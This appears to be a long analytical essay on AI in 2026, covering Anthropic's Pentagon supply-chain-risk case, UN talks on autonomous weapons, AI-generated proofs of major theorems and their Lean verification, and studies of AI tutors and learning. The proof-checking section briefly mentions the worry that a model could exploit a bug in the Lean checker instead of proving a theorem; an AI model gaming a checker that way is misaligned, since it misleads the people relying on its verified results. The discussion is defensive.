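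That is a good reason for an army not to depend on a supplier whose limits it rejects, but a weaker reason for the designation, because the department could have canceled its contract and bought another model without deciding what its contractors may use. But the majority thought checking every contractor's use of Claude separately would have been slow and uncertain.

The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. The Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). On 20 November, with the request still pending,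 Morse predicted that the court would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favored the executive (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

### "If we do not build it, others will"

Anthropic's refusal tests the argument that a company might as well build a dangerous system because a competitor will if it doesn't. Wiener had the same worry in 1947. The argument has three premises: a competitor will supply the system, the competitor's system will do as much harm, and the company will only lose money and influence by refusing.

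Maven is good evidence for the first premise. In 2018, Google employees asked their company to cancel its part in the project, which at the time used AI to detect vehicles and other objects in drone footage. In a letter quoted in Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, they wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war". Google let its contract lapse, Palantir took over much of the work, and eight years later Maven was helping to choose targets in Iran. Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in 2025.

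A competitor again stepped in quickly in 2026. On 27 February, the day of Hegseth's deadline, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models for the department's classified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. The second condition is looser than Anthropic's, because a commander can be responsible for a weapon that chooses its own targets. But the department accepted some written limits from a competitor, so the argument was wrong if it implied refusing could achieve nothing. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's refusal helped OpenAI get those limits.

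The second premise matters because a replacement can come later, work less well or have stricter terms. If there is a 90% chance that a competitor will supply an equally harmful system, refusing still prevents a tenth of the expected harm, which may matter more than a contract if the harm is very large. The argument is therefore strongest when the company has many equally capable rivals, but only a few companies make models as capable as Claude.

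The government can also make the first premise true by punishing companies that refuse. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the September ruling, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Someone might refuse even if all three premises were true. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job developing them. If he declines, a more enthusiastic chemist will get it. Williams thought something has gone wrong if George must take the job just because the weapons will be built either way, since what he does with his life should count for more than that. The futility argument would also excuse a hired killer whose client would otherwise hire someone else.

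Integrity is a weaker defense when refusing makes things worse for other people. If George would have slowed the work down, more people may die because he refused. But Anthropic had a simpler reason to refuse, at least for weapons. A company that believes its product is too unreliable for a task shouldn't sell it for that task, even if a competitor would, just as an engineer shouldn't certify a weak bridge even if a colleague would. The buyer may still go to a competitor, but it will at least have been warned.

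The argument is harder to dismiss between countries. A company that refuses a contract loses revenue, but a country whose drones need a radio link may lose a battle when its enemy jams the signal. Jamming is a major reason both sides in Ukraine want drones that can finish an attack by themselves. The argument supports building such weapons only if the enemy can't be persuaded to stop as well, so it is also an argument for a treaty. In 1995, countries used the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to ban blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely.

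### The UN talks after November 2026

Countries tried to begin negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons at the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set the end of the year as the deadline for starting, and most countries taking part were willing. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports the Stop Killer Robots campaign's count of supporters halfway through the week. But the CCW decides by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

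Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. The whole conference then met informally. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text shrank over the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol became one for an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about 2:00 a.m., the draft still called on countries to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were gone by 3:30.

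The final text instructs countries to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. It doesn't settle whether the instrument will be binding or what it will prohibit. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this "a significant step forward". *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called it a significant achievement but conceded that the outcome was a glass either half full or half empty. Campaigners called the mandate watered down.

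The campaigners' reading is closer to the text, since Russia and the United States can still veto anything that comes of it. The September definition is more substantial progress, because a future treaty will need one. But countries disagree about what human control requires. Turkey accepted the September text on the understanding that it doesn't require constant direct human control over a weapon, and opposes using the group's work as the basis for a binding treaty.

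Countries that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* suggests wide support for action in the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), former UN nuclear official Tariq Rauf compares this possibility with the Oslo Process, which led to a ban on cluster munitions in 2008 without the major military powers. He expects the choice to depend on whether the next two years of talks produce anything.

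Such a treaty would bind the countries least likely to build the weapons, though it might also make them harder to sell and more embarrassing to use. The ban on antipersonnel mines had both effects for a generation, although Russia, China and the United States never joined it. In 2025, Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia, decided to leave it.

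## Mathematics after machines began proving the major theorems

A machine that proves a theorem doesn't kill or condemn anyone, so the gravest objections to autonomous weapons and sentencing programs don't apply to it. Many mathematicians have still found the results of 2026 distressing. Some fear for their jobs, and others think mathematics loses something when a machine rather than a person finds a true result.

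### What AI proved in 2026

On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) called this the first historically significant proof by an AI model.

By July, Anthropic's model Fable had produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem about maps that use polynomial formulas to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. Each map has a determinant, computed from its formulas, that measures how much the map stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first one. The counterexample shows that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Readers can check it by computing the determinant and confirming that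 two different inputs give the same output. Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that it is extremely quick to verify, but brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called it one of the biggest days in mathematical history (*The Mathocalypse*, 2026). The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that computers can solve only approximately. One such problem, Max Cut, is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. The standard method always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, which means a fast method almost certainly doesn't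 exist.

On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had made with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how irregularly prime numbers can be distributed. A number near *x* has a chance of about 1/ln *x* of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these chances predicts about 78,630 primes below one million, and the true count is 78,498. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if the hypothesis is true, the error in the predicted number of primes up to *n* is less than √*n* × ln *n*/(8π) for every *n* of at least 2,657. At one million, that limit is about 550, and the actual error is about 130.

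### How people checked the proofs

Alpöge released his proof only as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules of logic, so nobody has to understand a proof to know it is valid. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain a shared library of mathematics in Lean, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

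Dozens of people compiled the code. Two programs then compared the theorem it proves with the library's statement of the hypothesis, in case a changed definition had made the statement trivial. Several independent checkers also accepted the proof, including two that come with proofs of their own reliability. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains that he wrote one of these after AI models became good at finding bugs in Lean. Some people worried that a model might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, though he has never seen one do so unless asked.

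Human proofs rarely get this much scrutiny. Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that on the day of Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people using AI models had reported problems in the proof. Aaronson wrote in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nobody had yet needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, though people had retracted several without one. Doubts about correctness are therefore a weak reason to prefer human proofs to formally checked ones.

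### Thurston on what proofs are for

William Thurston, who transformed the study of three-dimensional spaces, argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the aim of mathematics is to advance human understanding, and that proving theorems is one way to do that. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had used a computer to check the many cases in their proof that four colors are enough for any map. Thurston thought the proof was controversial because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and a long list of checked cases didn't help them. In his view, the controversy had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true.

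His own career gave him another example. In the 1970s, he proved so many results about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, that other mathematicians left the subject within a few years. His papers were hard to learn from, and students heard that he was cleaning the field out. He thought interesting questions remained. When he moved to three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining his ideas, and that field grew. So a person, and not only a machine, can drive others out of a field by proving theorems faster than they can absorb them.

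Philosophers have used Thurston's view to deny that AI has solved these problems. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a logical proof, which a mechanical procedure can check, from an intelligible proof, whose ideas people can grasp and use elsewhere. Logical proofs used to be intelligible too, because nobody could write an enormous valid proof without understanding its main ideas. De Toffoli and Duede argue that a real solution needs a proof that is both logical and intelligible, and that OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, was so far only an answer rather than a solution.

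An answer nobody understands can still be very useful, even though people want more than an answer. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis or its generalized version, both of which Alpöge proved. Those theorems no longer depend on an unproved assumption, even though nobody yet understands the proof.

### Learning from a machine's proof

Thurston's view doesn't require a person to find the proof. When a human mathematician proves a theorem, everyone else has to learn the proof secondhand, and they can still understand it very well. If people can learn proofs equally well from a machine, they lose none of the understanding that Thurston cared about.

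Mathematicians substantially improved on the unit distance result within weeks. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The algorithm makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, a combination researchers had sought for decades. In a passage quoted in Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the three wrote that the model GPT-6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention" and that they had verified, simplified and clarified the argument.

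Simplifying a proof requires knowing which parts are essential, so these three probably understand the algorithm about as well as if they had invented it. That understanding is also most of what anyone gained, because fast algorithms already existed. Since 1995 researchers have had a linear-time algorithm that uses random choices, and in 2000 Bernard Chazelle found one that doesn't use them and is slower by only a tiny factor for any network that could exist. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) describes a more even collaboration on a related problem, in which the researchers developed the ideas in discussions with a model and then checked everything themselves.

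Other proofs have been much harder to learn from. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward the Unique Games Conjecture for many years, texted her first impressions of the proof to her husband, Aaronson. In the texts he published on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, she complained of irrelevant citations and unclear arguments, and said the paper was impossible to read without AI help. She also said the paper introduces a completely new code with a strange recursive construction. When she asked an OpenAI model what one component of the proof achieved, it pieced together an answer from claims scattered across the paper.

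The Riemann proof is harder to understand. Alpöge first said that it would take more than 250,000 pages to write out, but *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this figure a joke and that the real length is about 60,000 pages. Aaronson expects people to need years to reconstruct the ideas. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranks three results announced the same day from most to least "digested", with the Riemann proof last. The top-ranked result is a human-readable proof, which Alpöge and two colleagues wrote with heavy AI assistance, that an idealized fluid can develop a singularity.

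A readable paper alongside the code doesn't always help. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't match the written one. If they are right, the computer has certified the theorem, but a student who works through the paper could learn a faulty argument.

These are objections to badly written proofs, and a better machine could overcome them. It could write a clear account, explain why the obvious approaches fail and answer as many questions as readers wanted to ask. People also learn by struggling with a problem, but they can still do that before they read the solution.

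### Problems as a source of new mathematics

On 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement about Navier–Stokes, Tao (2026) warned on Mastodon that a primarily AI-generated solution could contaminate that problem "as a source of further advances". Better writing might not remove this concern. He noted that a solution would have little direct use, since engineers and weather forecasters already know from experience how well their fluid simulations work. The problem was valuable largely because trying to solve it led people to develop new methods.

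The strongest argument for leaving some problems to people is that even failed attempts can lead to new mathematics, so the benefit goes beyond the pleasure of solving them. For example, failed attempts to prove Fermat's Last Theorem helped create modern algebraic number theory. If someone had found an unreadable proof in 1800, fewer people might have tried.

But mathematicians can keep working on a problem after it has been solved. They first proved in 1896 that the chance of a number near *x* being prime is about 1/ln *x*. More than fifty years later, Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős found a proof that used only elementary methods, which helped Selberg win a Fields Medal. Researchers also kept working on the equations of fluid motion after September 2026, as the readable proof in Tao's November list shows. Two months is too short to judge his prediction, though.

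Whether people return to a solved problem depends partly on whether their colleagues reward it. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes giving new and compelling "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit traditionally given to proofs of open problems. This would have helped even before AI, since Thurston's readers also needed explanations more than further theorems. It would not be a permanent solution, because machines may come to write the best explanations too.

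### The survey of early-career mathematicians

Understanding also requires people willing to spend years acquiring it. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs at almost 60 institutions in at least five countries. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before OpenAI's release of 6 October, and none could have known about the Riemann proof.

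DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey, adds that more than three-quarters said the speed of AI progress had reduced their motivation to do research. Over half of those who used AI in their research disliked using it, but more than 60% paid for a subscription themselves. About 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month on the most expensive version of ChatGPT. DeepTech attributes this spending mostly to fear of falling behind in the race to publish.

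The three researchers, graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had planned a small survey of their own department, but the questionnaire spread to other universities. The sample isn't random, and people who are upset about AI may have been more likely to respond. Those who said they were less likely to stay also won't necessarily leave. More senior mathematicians can sound quite different. In *The Future of Mathematics*, Avigad (2026) finds the tone of the community's online responses generally positive and encouraging, although he expects daily professional life to change.

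If many young mathematicians do leave, fewer people will be able to follow even a perfectly written proof. Aougab (2026) argues in *Navigating the AI crisis* that, whatever one thinks mathematics is for, people can't achieve that purpose without ample opportunity to study and think about mathematics. He mocks the alternative view that society should divide resources among people, computer models and planks of wood according to how much mathematical truth each produces.

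Aougab also holds that mathematics is by definition a human practice. That is less persuasive than his argument about opportunity, since a definition can't show that people should go on doing something. The argument about opportunity supports paying to train mathematicians however good machines become, but it doesn't support keeping machines away from open problems, because trainees can learn from what machines find.

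### Internal goods, games and achievement

Suppose a future machine proves every theorem anyone asks about and explains each one beautifully, and universities keep training mathematicians. Several philosophers have described what might still be missing.

In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre imagined teaching chess to a child who would rather have candy. If an adult pays the child in candy for playing and winning, the child has every reason to cheat. Eventually the child may come to enjoy what is specific to chess, such as a particular kind of analytical skill and imagination, and cheating would then defeat the purpose. MacIntyre called candy, money and fame external goods because people can get them in other ways. Internal goods are available only to people who take part in the practice.

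In mathematics, a machine mainly threatens the external goods, such as the prizes and career that come from being first to prove a famous theorem. The pleasure of seeing why an argument works is an internal good, and it doesn't depend on being first. But machines could threaten the internal goods indirectly because, as MacIntyre pointed out, practices need institutions to survive, and institutions are concerned with money and status. A department that hired people for proving theorems may stop hiring, and then fewer people will have time to reach the parts of mathematics that offer many of its internal goods.

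Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole but accepts rules that forbid it, because the rules make the game possible. Suits imagined a utopia with no work left to do, where anyone who wanted to do science would have to treat it as a game and avoid looking up the answer. A mathematician who ignores a machine's proof of the Riemann hypothesis and looks for her own is now in a similar position, because she has chosen a difficulty that was unavoidable before 2026.

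John Danaher and Sven Nyholm described the loss more directly in *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021). An achievement gap, the positive counterpart of a responsibility gap, occurs when something good happens through a machine and no person deserves much credit for it. How great an achievement is depends partly on the value of the result, how much the person contributed and how much effort it took.

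By this standard, the gap varies a lot among the results of 2026. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, emphasizes that Alpöge guided the model for months, so the proof is partly his achievement. According to a *Quanta* report that Torres summarizes, most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. Khanna and his colleagues fall in between, because they did skilled work but say they didn't contribute the main ideas.

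The gap can hurt people who were not involved in the AI's work. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) describes "a complicated mix of feelings" on learning that OpenAI's latest results included a problem he had spent a couple of years on in graduate school. That work had led to some of the results he was proudest of. Those results are still achievements, since a later and stronger theorem doesn't undo the effort or skill behind them. But other people may now be less interested in building on them, and a researcher may reasonably mind that.

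### Why mathematics is not like chess

Chess seems reassuring. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and no person has had a realistic chance against the best programs for many years. Enormous numbers of people still play, and crowds watch human championships, where organizers disqualify anyone they catch using a program.

De Toffoli and Duede quote Tristan Buckmaster, one of the mathematicians who worked on the singularity results, who called the Navier–Stokes announcement "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". They accept that the value of a game lies partly in playing it, and cite the party game Twister, which hardly anyone plays to win. But they consider treating mathematics as a game an unnecessary retreat, because mathematicians also ask new questions, develop concepts, connect distant subjects and teach.

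That answer is only partly reassuring, because machines may learn to do those things too. Moshkovitz says the Unique Games proof already contains a new kind of code. A more lasting difference between mathematics and chess is that other people need mathematical results. Nobody outside a chess game depends on its outcome, so players can ban computers without hurting anyone else. If mathematicians refused to use machines, physicists, engineers and other mathematicians would miss out on useful theorems and algorithms.

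Each chess game is also new, so Kasparov could play again the next day, but nobody can now be the first to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematics competitions are closer to chess, since people compete in them even though someone has already solved every problem. Research can keep some of the same pleasures, but not the satisfaction of finding out something that nobody knew.

### Enjoyment and the case for withholding results

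The economist Herbert Simon asked in 1973 whether people should deliberately sacrifice efficiency to make work more rewarding. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) tested how people weigh better results against a worker's enjoyment. The 800 participants played managers who assigned projects to either an AI system or a human worker. Participants saw how accurate each was likely to be and how much the worker would enjoy the project compared with another task.

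In the first experiment, with 200 participants, the typical manager was undecided when the AI was 10 percentage points more accurate and the worker's enjoyment of the project was about 35 points, or about 3.5 points of enjoyment for each point of accuracy. Participants cared more about sparing a worker an unpleasant task than about offering a pleasant one.

The other 600 participants also learned how much was at stake. They treated one point of accuracy as worth 3.0 points of enjoyment for low-stakes projects, 4.0 for medium-stakes projects and 6.1 for high-stakes projects. Enjoyment could not exceed 100 points, so at these rates it could offset an accuracy gap of at most about 34 points when the stakes were low and 16 when they were high.

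These were imaginary workplace projects, and the managers lost nothing by being generous, so the rates may not hold for mathematics. The experiment also doesn't show what people ought to choose. But the pattern is sensible, because enjoyment is a real reason to give work to a person, and that reason weakens as other people have more to lose.

An individual therefore still has a reason to keep doing mathematics. Someone who loves number theory can work on a solved problem without reading the solution, and this takes almost nothing from other people. Some mathematicians have gone further and given up AI altogether. *Following the "mathocalypse," mathematicians consider the future* (Chu, 2026) reports that people call them "AI vegans". They can make this choice for themselves without showing that everyone else should do the same.

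Asking a laboratory to withhold a proof is a much larger demand, since everyone who wants the result, including many mathematicians, has to go without it so that others can have the satisfaction of finding it. Aaronson recalls David Hilbert's remark that if he awoke after a thousand years, his first question would be whether anyone had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Hilbert would presumably have wanted to hear the answer even if a machine had found it.

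Withholding might also achieve little. On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof of Leslie Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, and OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. The argument that a competitor will build something anyway is often an excuse when the product is a weapon, but it was correct in this case.

Mathematicians can reasonably ask for less. The Washington Post reports that more than 2,300 people have signed the Leiden Declaration, which sets out guidelines for using AI in mathematics ethically and transparently. A company could also pay people to make its proofs readable, and could say clearly how much of the work a person did. A long delay between announcing a proof and publishing it would probably be a mistake. *Quanta*'s *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who hurried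 to publish their own milestone because of a rumor that an AI proof was coming.

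## Schoolwork, where the product matters less than doing it

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is useful to people who had no part in finding it, but a teacher assigns a 15-year-old an essay on *Macbeth* so that the student learns from writing it and the teacher can see what the student has learned. A chatbot that writes an excellent essay for the student defeats both aims. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes compares schoolwork to exercise: people who want to build muscle "don't bring a forklift to the gym". Better chatbots make the problem worse, because a clumsy essay at least gives the student something to correct.

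### Three purposes of an essay

One purpose of an essay is to build the student's skill at finding evidence, putting it in order and noticing when it doesn't support her claim.

A second purpose is to show the student's skill. The teacher uses the essay to decide what to teach next, and the school uses it to certify what the student can do. An essay written by a chatbot misleads both. This purpose is the easiest to serve without essays, because a teacher who no longer trusts them can question the student for ten minutes instead.

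The third purpose is to help the student form her own view. A student who starts an essay on lowering the voting age with no opinion may form one while writing, and other people can then challenge it. An assistant can influence her view without writing the whole essay. In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with an AI assistant that favored one side. The assistant's bias influenced what those people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

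### The experiment in Turkey

In the fall of 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on building skill, which tested AI help in math with nearly 1,000 students at a large Turkish high school. Their 2024 paper, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

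The researchers assigned whole classes to three groups, which differed only during practice. One group had its textbooks and notes. Another also had GPT Base, a plain chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with much longer instructions. Teachers supplied it with the solution to each problem and common student mistakes. Its instructions were to ask what the student had tried, offer hints gradually and never give the full solution.

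These are the average scores out of 100, adjusted for earlier grades and other differences:

| Group | Practice | Exam without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

Compared with students who had no AI, those with GPT Base scored 48% higher in practice and 17% lower on the exam. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but made almost no difference to exam scores. GPT Tutor prevented the harm, but *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) cautions that this is not evidence that students learned more with it.

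*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier draft, suggests that the problem was students copying from GPT Base rather than being misled by its mistakes, even though it answered only about half of the practice problems correctly. The most common message was "What is the answer?" When GPT Base reasoned badly about a practice problem, students did worse on that problem, but there was no sign that they also did worse on the matching exam problem. This is what one would expect if they had copied the answer without learning the method, which would be just as easy with a chatbot that was always right.

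The students didn't notice the effect. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they would have without it.

### AI tutors that improve learning

Gregory Kestin and colleagues reported much better results in 2025 from an introductory physics course at Harvard. Each student learned one topic from an AI tutor and another in class, in random order. Students learned about twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The class was a demanding comparison because students solved problems together and received feedback. One of the researchers told the Harvard Gazette (2024) that the course was already "very, very well taught".

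KQED reports that Kestin gave the tutor the same feedback notes he planned to use in class and told it to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer. The researchers recommended such tutors for introducing new material, which would leave more class time for advanced problems and group work. They tested students right after each lesson, so the results don't show how much the students remembered later.

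Newer models can teach with less preparation. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,383 students practicing for the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools. The students took a test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and then took a different test without help. Those with AI tutors improved by about 6 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or roughly one and a half to two more correct answers out of 27.

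Human tutors did better than AI tutors by 0.6 points, and the researchers called the two equivalent overall, but not on the verbal section. One of the AI tutors that matched the humans cost about 7 cents per session, while a human tutor cost about $75 an hour. The study comes from a company, Handshake AI, and an hour of test preparation is a small part of an education. But the study is good evidence that AI can give students help that most families can't afford.

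Even ordinary ChatGPT can help students learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 students at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Those allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test they took without it immediately afterwards. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though chance could more easily explain that gap.

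Most of the students who used ChatGPT asked it to explain things, but about six only had it write for them. These few handed in much better essays than the students without AI, but their advantage was gone when they wrote another essay unaided a week later. The group is too small to prove much by itself. Contractor and Reyes also found six experiments in which researchers randomly steered some learners toward working with an AI tool instead of taking its answers. In four of them, those learners did better on later tests.

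### Homework in a Chinese county

The Middlebury students had to stay in the lab for most of an hour, so they gained little by finishing early, but students who finish early at home can have the rest of the evening free.

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one Chinese county. The share who reported using AI rose from almost none in 2022 to about 80% by June 2025. They compared students who started using it with students who never did. After six months of use, homework scores were 18% higher and the time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. Scores on the entrance exams for high school and college eventually fell by 24% and 18%.

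About four-fifths of the AI users probably had AI do their homework, judging by how quickly they finished it and how well they did on it. The AI users who spent as long on homework as students without AI got similar exam scores to those students. Homework also became less reliable as evidence of skill, since a teacher who looked only at homework would have thought the class was improving.

The researchers didn't randomly assign students to use AI, and the losses are surprisingly large. Demombynes points out that the fall in monthly exam scores is more than four times the gain from a well-known AI tutoring program in Nigeria. He suggests that some students may have turned to AI when their parents left to find work elsewhere, and that their parents' absence could have lowered their scores anyway, though he doubts that this explains much of the result. If the estimates are right, a county where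 80% of students use AI should eventually do about 14 to 19% worse on the entrance exams than it would have done without AI. This could be checked by comparing the county's results with the rest of the province's. It is believable that students who outsource their homework learn less, but the size of the loss needs confirmation.

### Two overrated results

A much smaller study received more publicity. In 2025, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. The ChatGPT users had weaker connectivity between brain regions, as you'd expect when a machine is doing the work, and most couldn't accurately quote from the essay they had just written. Recordings made during a writing session can't show whether ChatGPT damages the brain, though some news reports concluded that it does.

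*Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2026) criticizes the study for making too many comparisons with too few people, for problems in its analysis of the brain recordings and for inconsistent reporting. The memory result doesn't depend on the brain recordings, and it matters for the third purpose of an essay, because someone who can't remember what she argued has probably not formed a view. But that result also needs to be tested in a larger study.

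Optimists have also relied on weak evidence. Futurism's *Lesson Unlearned* reports that Springer Nature retracted a widely shared paper that analyzed 51 earlier studies and claimed large benefits from ChatGPT. Discrepancies in the analysis had undermined the editor's confidence in its conclusions.

### What separates helpful designs from harmful ones

The helpful designs leave the student to do whatever the exercise is meant to teach. Kestin's tutor could reveal an answer, but it encouraged the student to try first. GPT Base was told to be a tutor and still gave out answers, so that instruction alone is not enough. Software can also help by choosing what to practice next. In a trial described by Knowledge at Wharton, all the students had the same AI tutor, but some got problems in a personalized order. Those students scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher on the final exam.

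Guardrails are harder to enforce outside the classroom. In Turkey, staff made sure that students with GPT Tutor didn't open other websites, but a student at home can switch to a plain chatbot whenever the tutor refuses to give the answer. Exams don't fully prevent copying, since the Turkish students copied even though the exam came later in the same session and counted toward their grades. They also misjudged how much they had learned, so short, frequent quizzes without AI might help by showing them what they haven't learned.

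### The calculator comparison

All of these experiments assume that unaided skill is worth having. A student can reasonably ask why she needs it if she will always have AI. Teachers used to warn, wrongly, that people wouldn't always have a calculator with them.

Calculators did much less damage than many parents feared. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart reviewed 79 studies in 1986 and found that students who used calculators alongside normal teaching generally got no worse at arithmetic on paper, and often got better. The exception was fourth grade, where sustained use seemed to hold back the basic skills of average students. This suggests that a calculator does little harm to students who have already learned the arithmetic it does for them.

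Bastani and colleagues gave two reasons why ChatGPT is different: it can do far more, and it is often wrong. The second reason is much weaker for school math now that AI models prove major theorems, but the first has become stronger. A calculator can divide 84 by 7, but the student has to work out that the problem calls for division. A chatbot can do both, and if she photographs the page, she doesn't have to read the problem. The calculator is therefore a fair precedent for using AI for one step of an exercise, but not for all of it.

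### Post-instrumental learning

*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (Yao, 2026) gives the student an answer that doesn't depend on AI making mistakes. Yao imagines an AI that flawlessly carries out every task people specify, but has no authority to decide which goals to pursue or who must answer for the results. People would still need to be able to set goals, give reasons, contest decisions, refuse or redesign a system, and take part in shared practices such as a seminar or a public hearing. Yao calls the learning that preserves these abilities "post-instrumental" because its main purpose is no longer to produce essays or calculations.

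Yao warns of "capacity dissolution", in which people keep getting good results but lose the ability to explain, challenge or repair them. Unlike the deskilling of doctors, this can happen while specialists keep their skills. In one of Yao's examples, a public agency sends an applicant a clear and correct decision, but nobody the applicant can reach is able to explain why the rule was written that way.

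An obvious objection is that nobody masters every skill they depend on. People fly without knowing how to land a plane, and they trust engineers to build bridges. Yao accepts this and asks only that society keep enough people who understand each system, and that everyone else have a way to reach them. That makes the argument more plausible, but it gives any particular student less reason to learn algebra, since she could leave the contesting to others.

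She can't leave all of it to others, because a challenge often starts when the affected person notices that something is wrong. A tenant has to read the letter, see that it lists two children instead of three, and explain the mistake, but she doesn't have to understand how the city allocates apartments. She needs reading, basic arithmetic and the ability to make an argument, but she doesn't need to know how to find the equation of a line parallel to another, which was one of the practice problems in Turkey.

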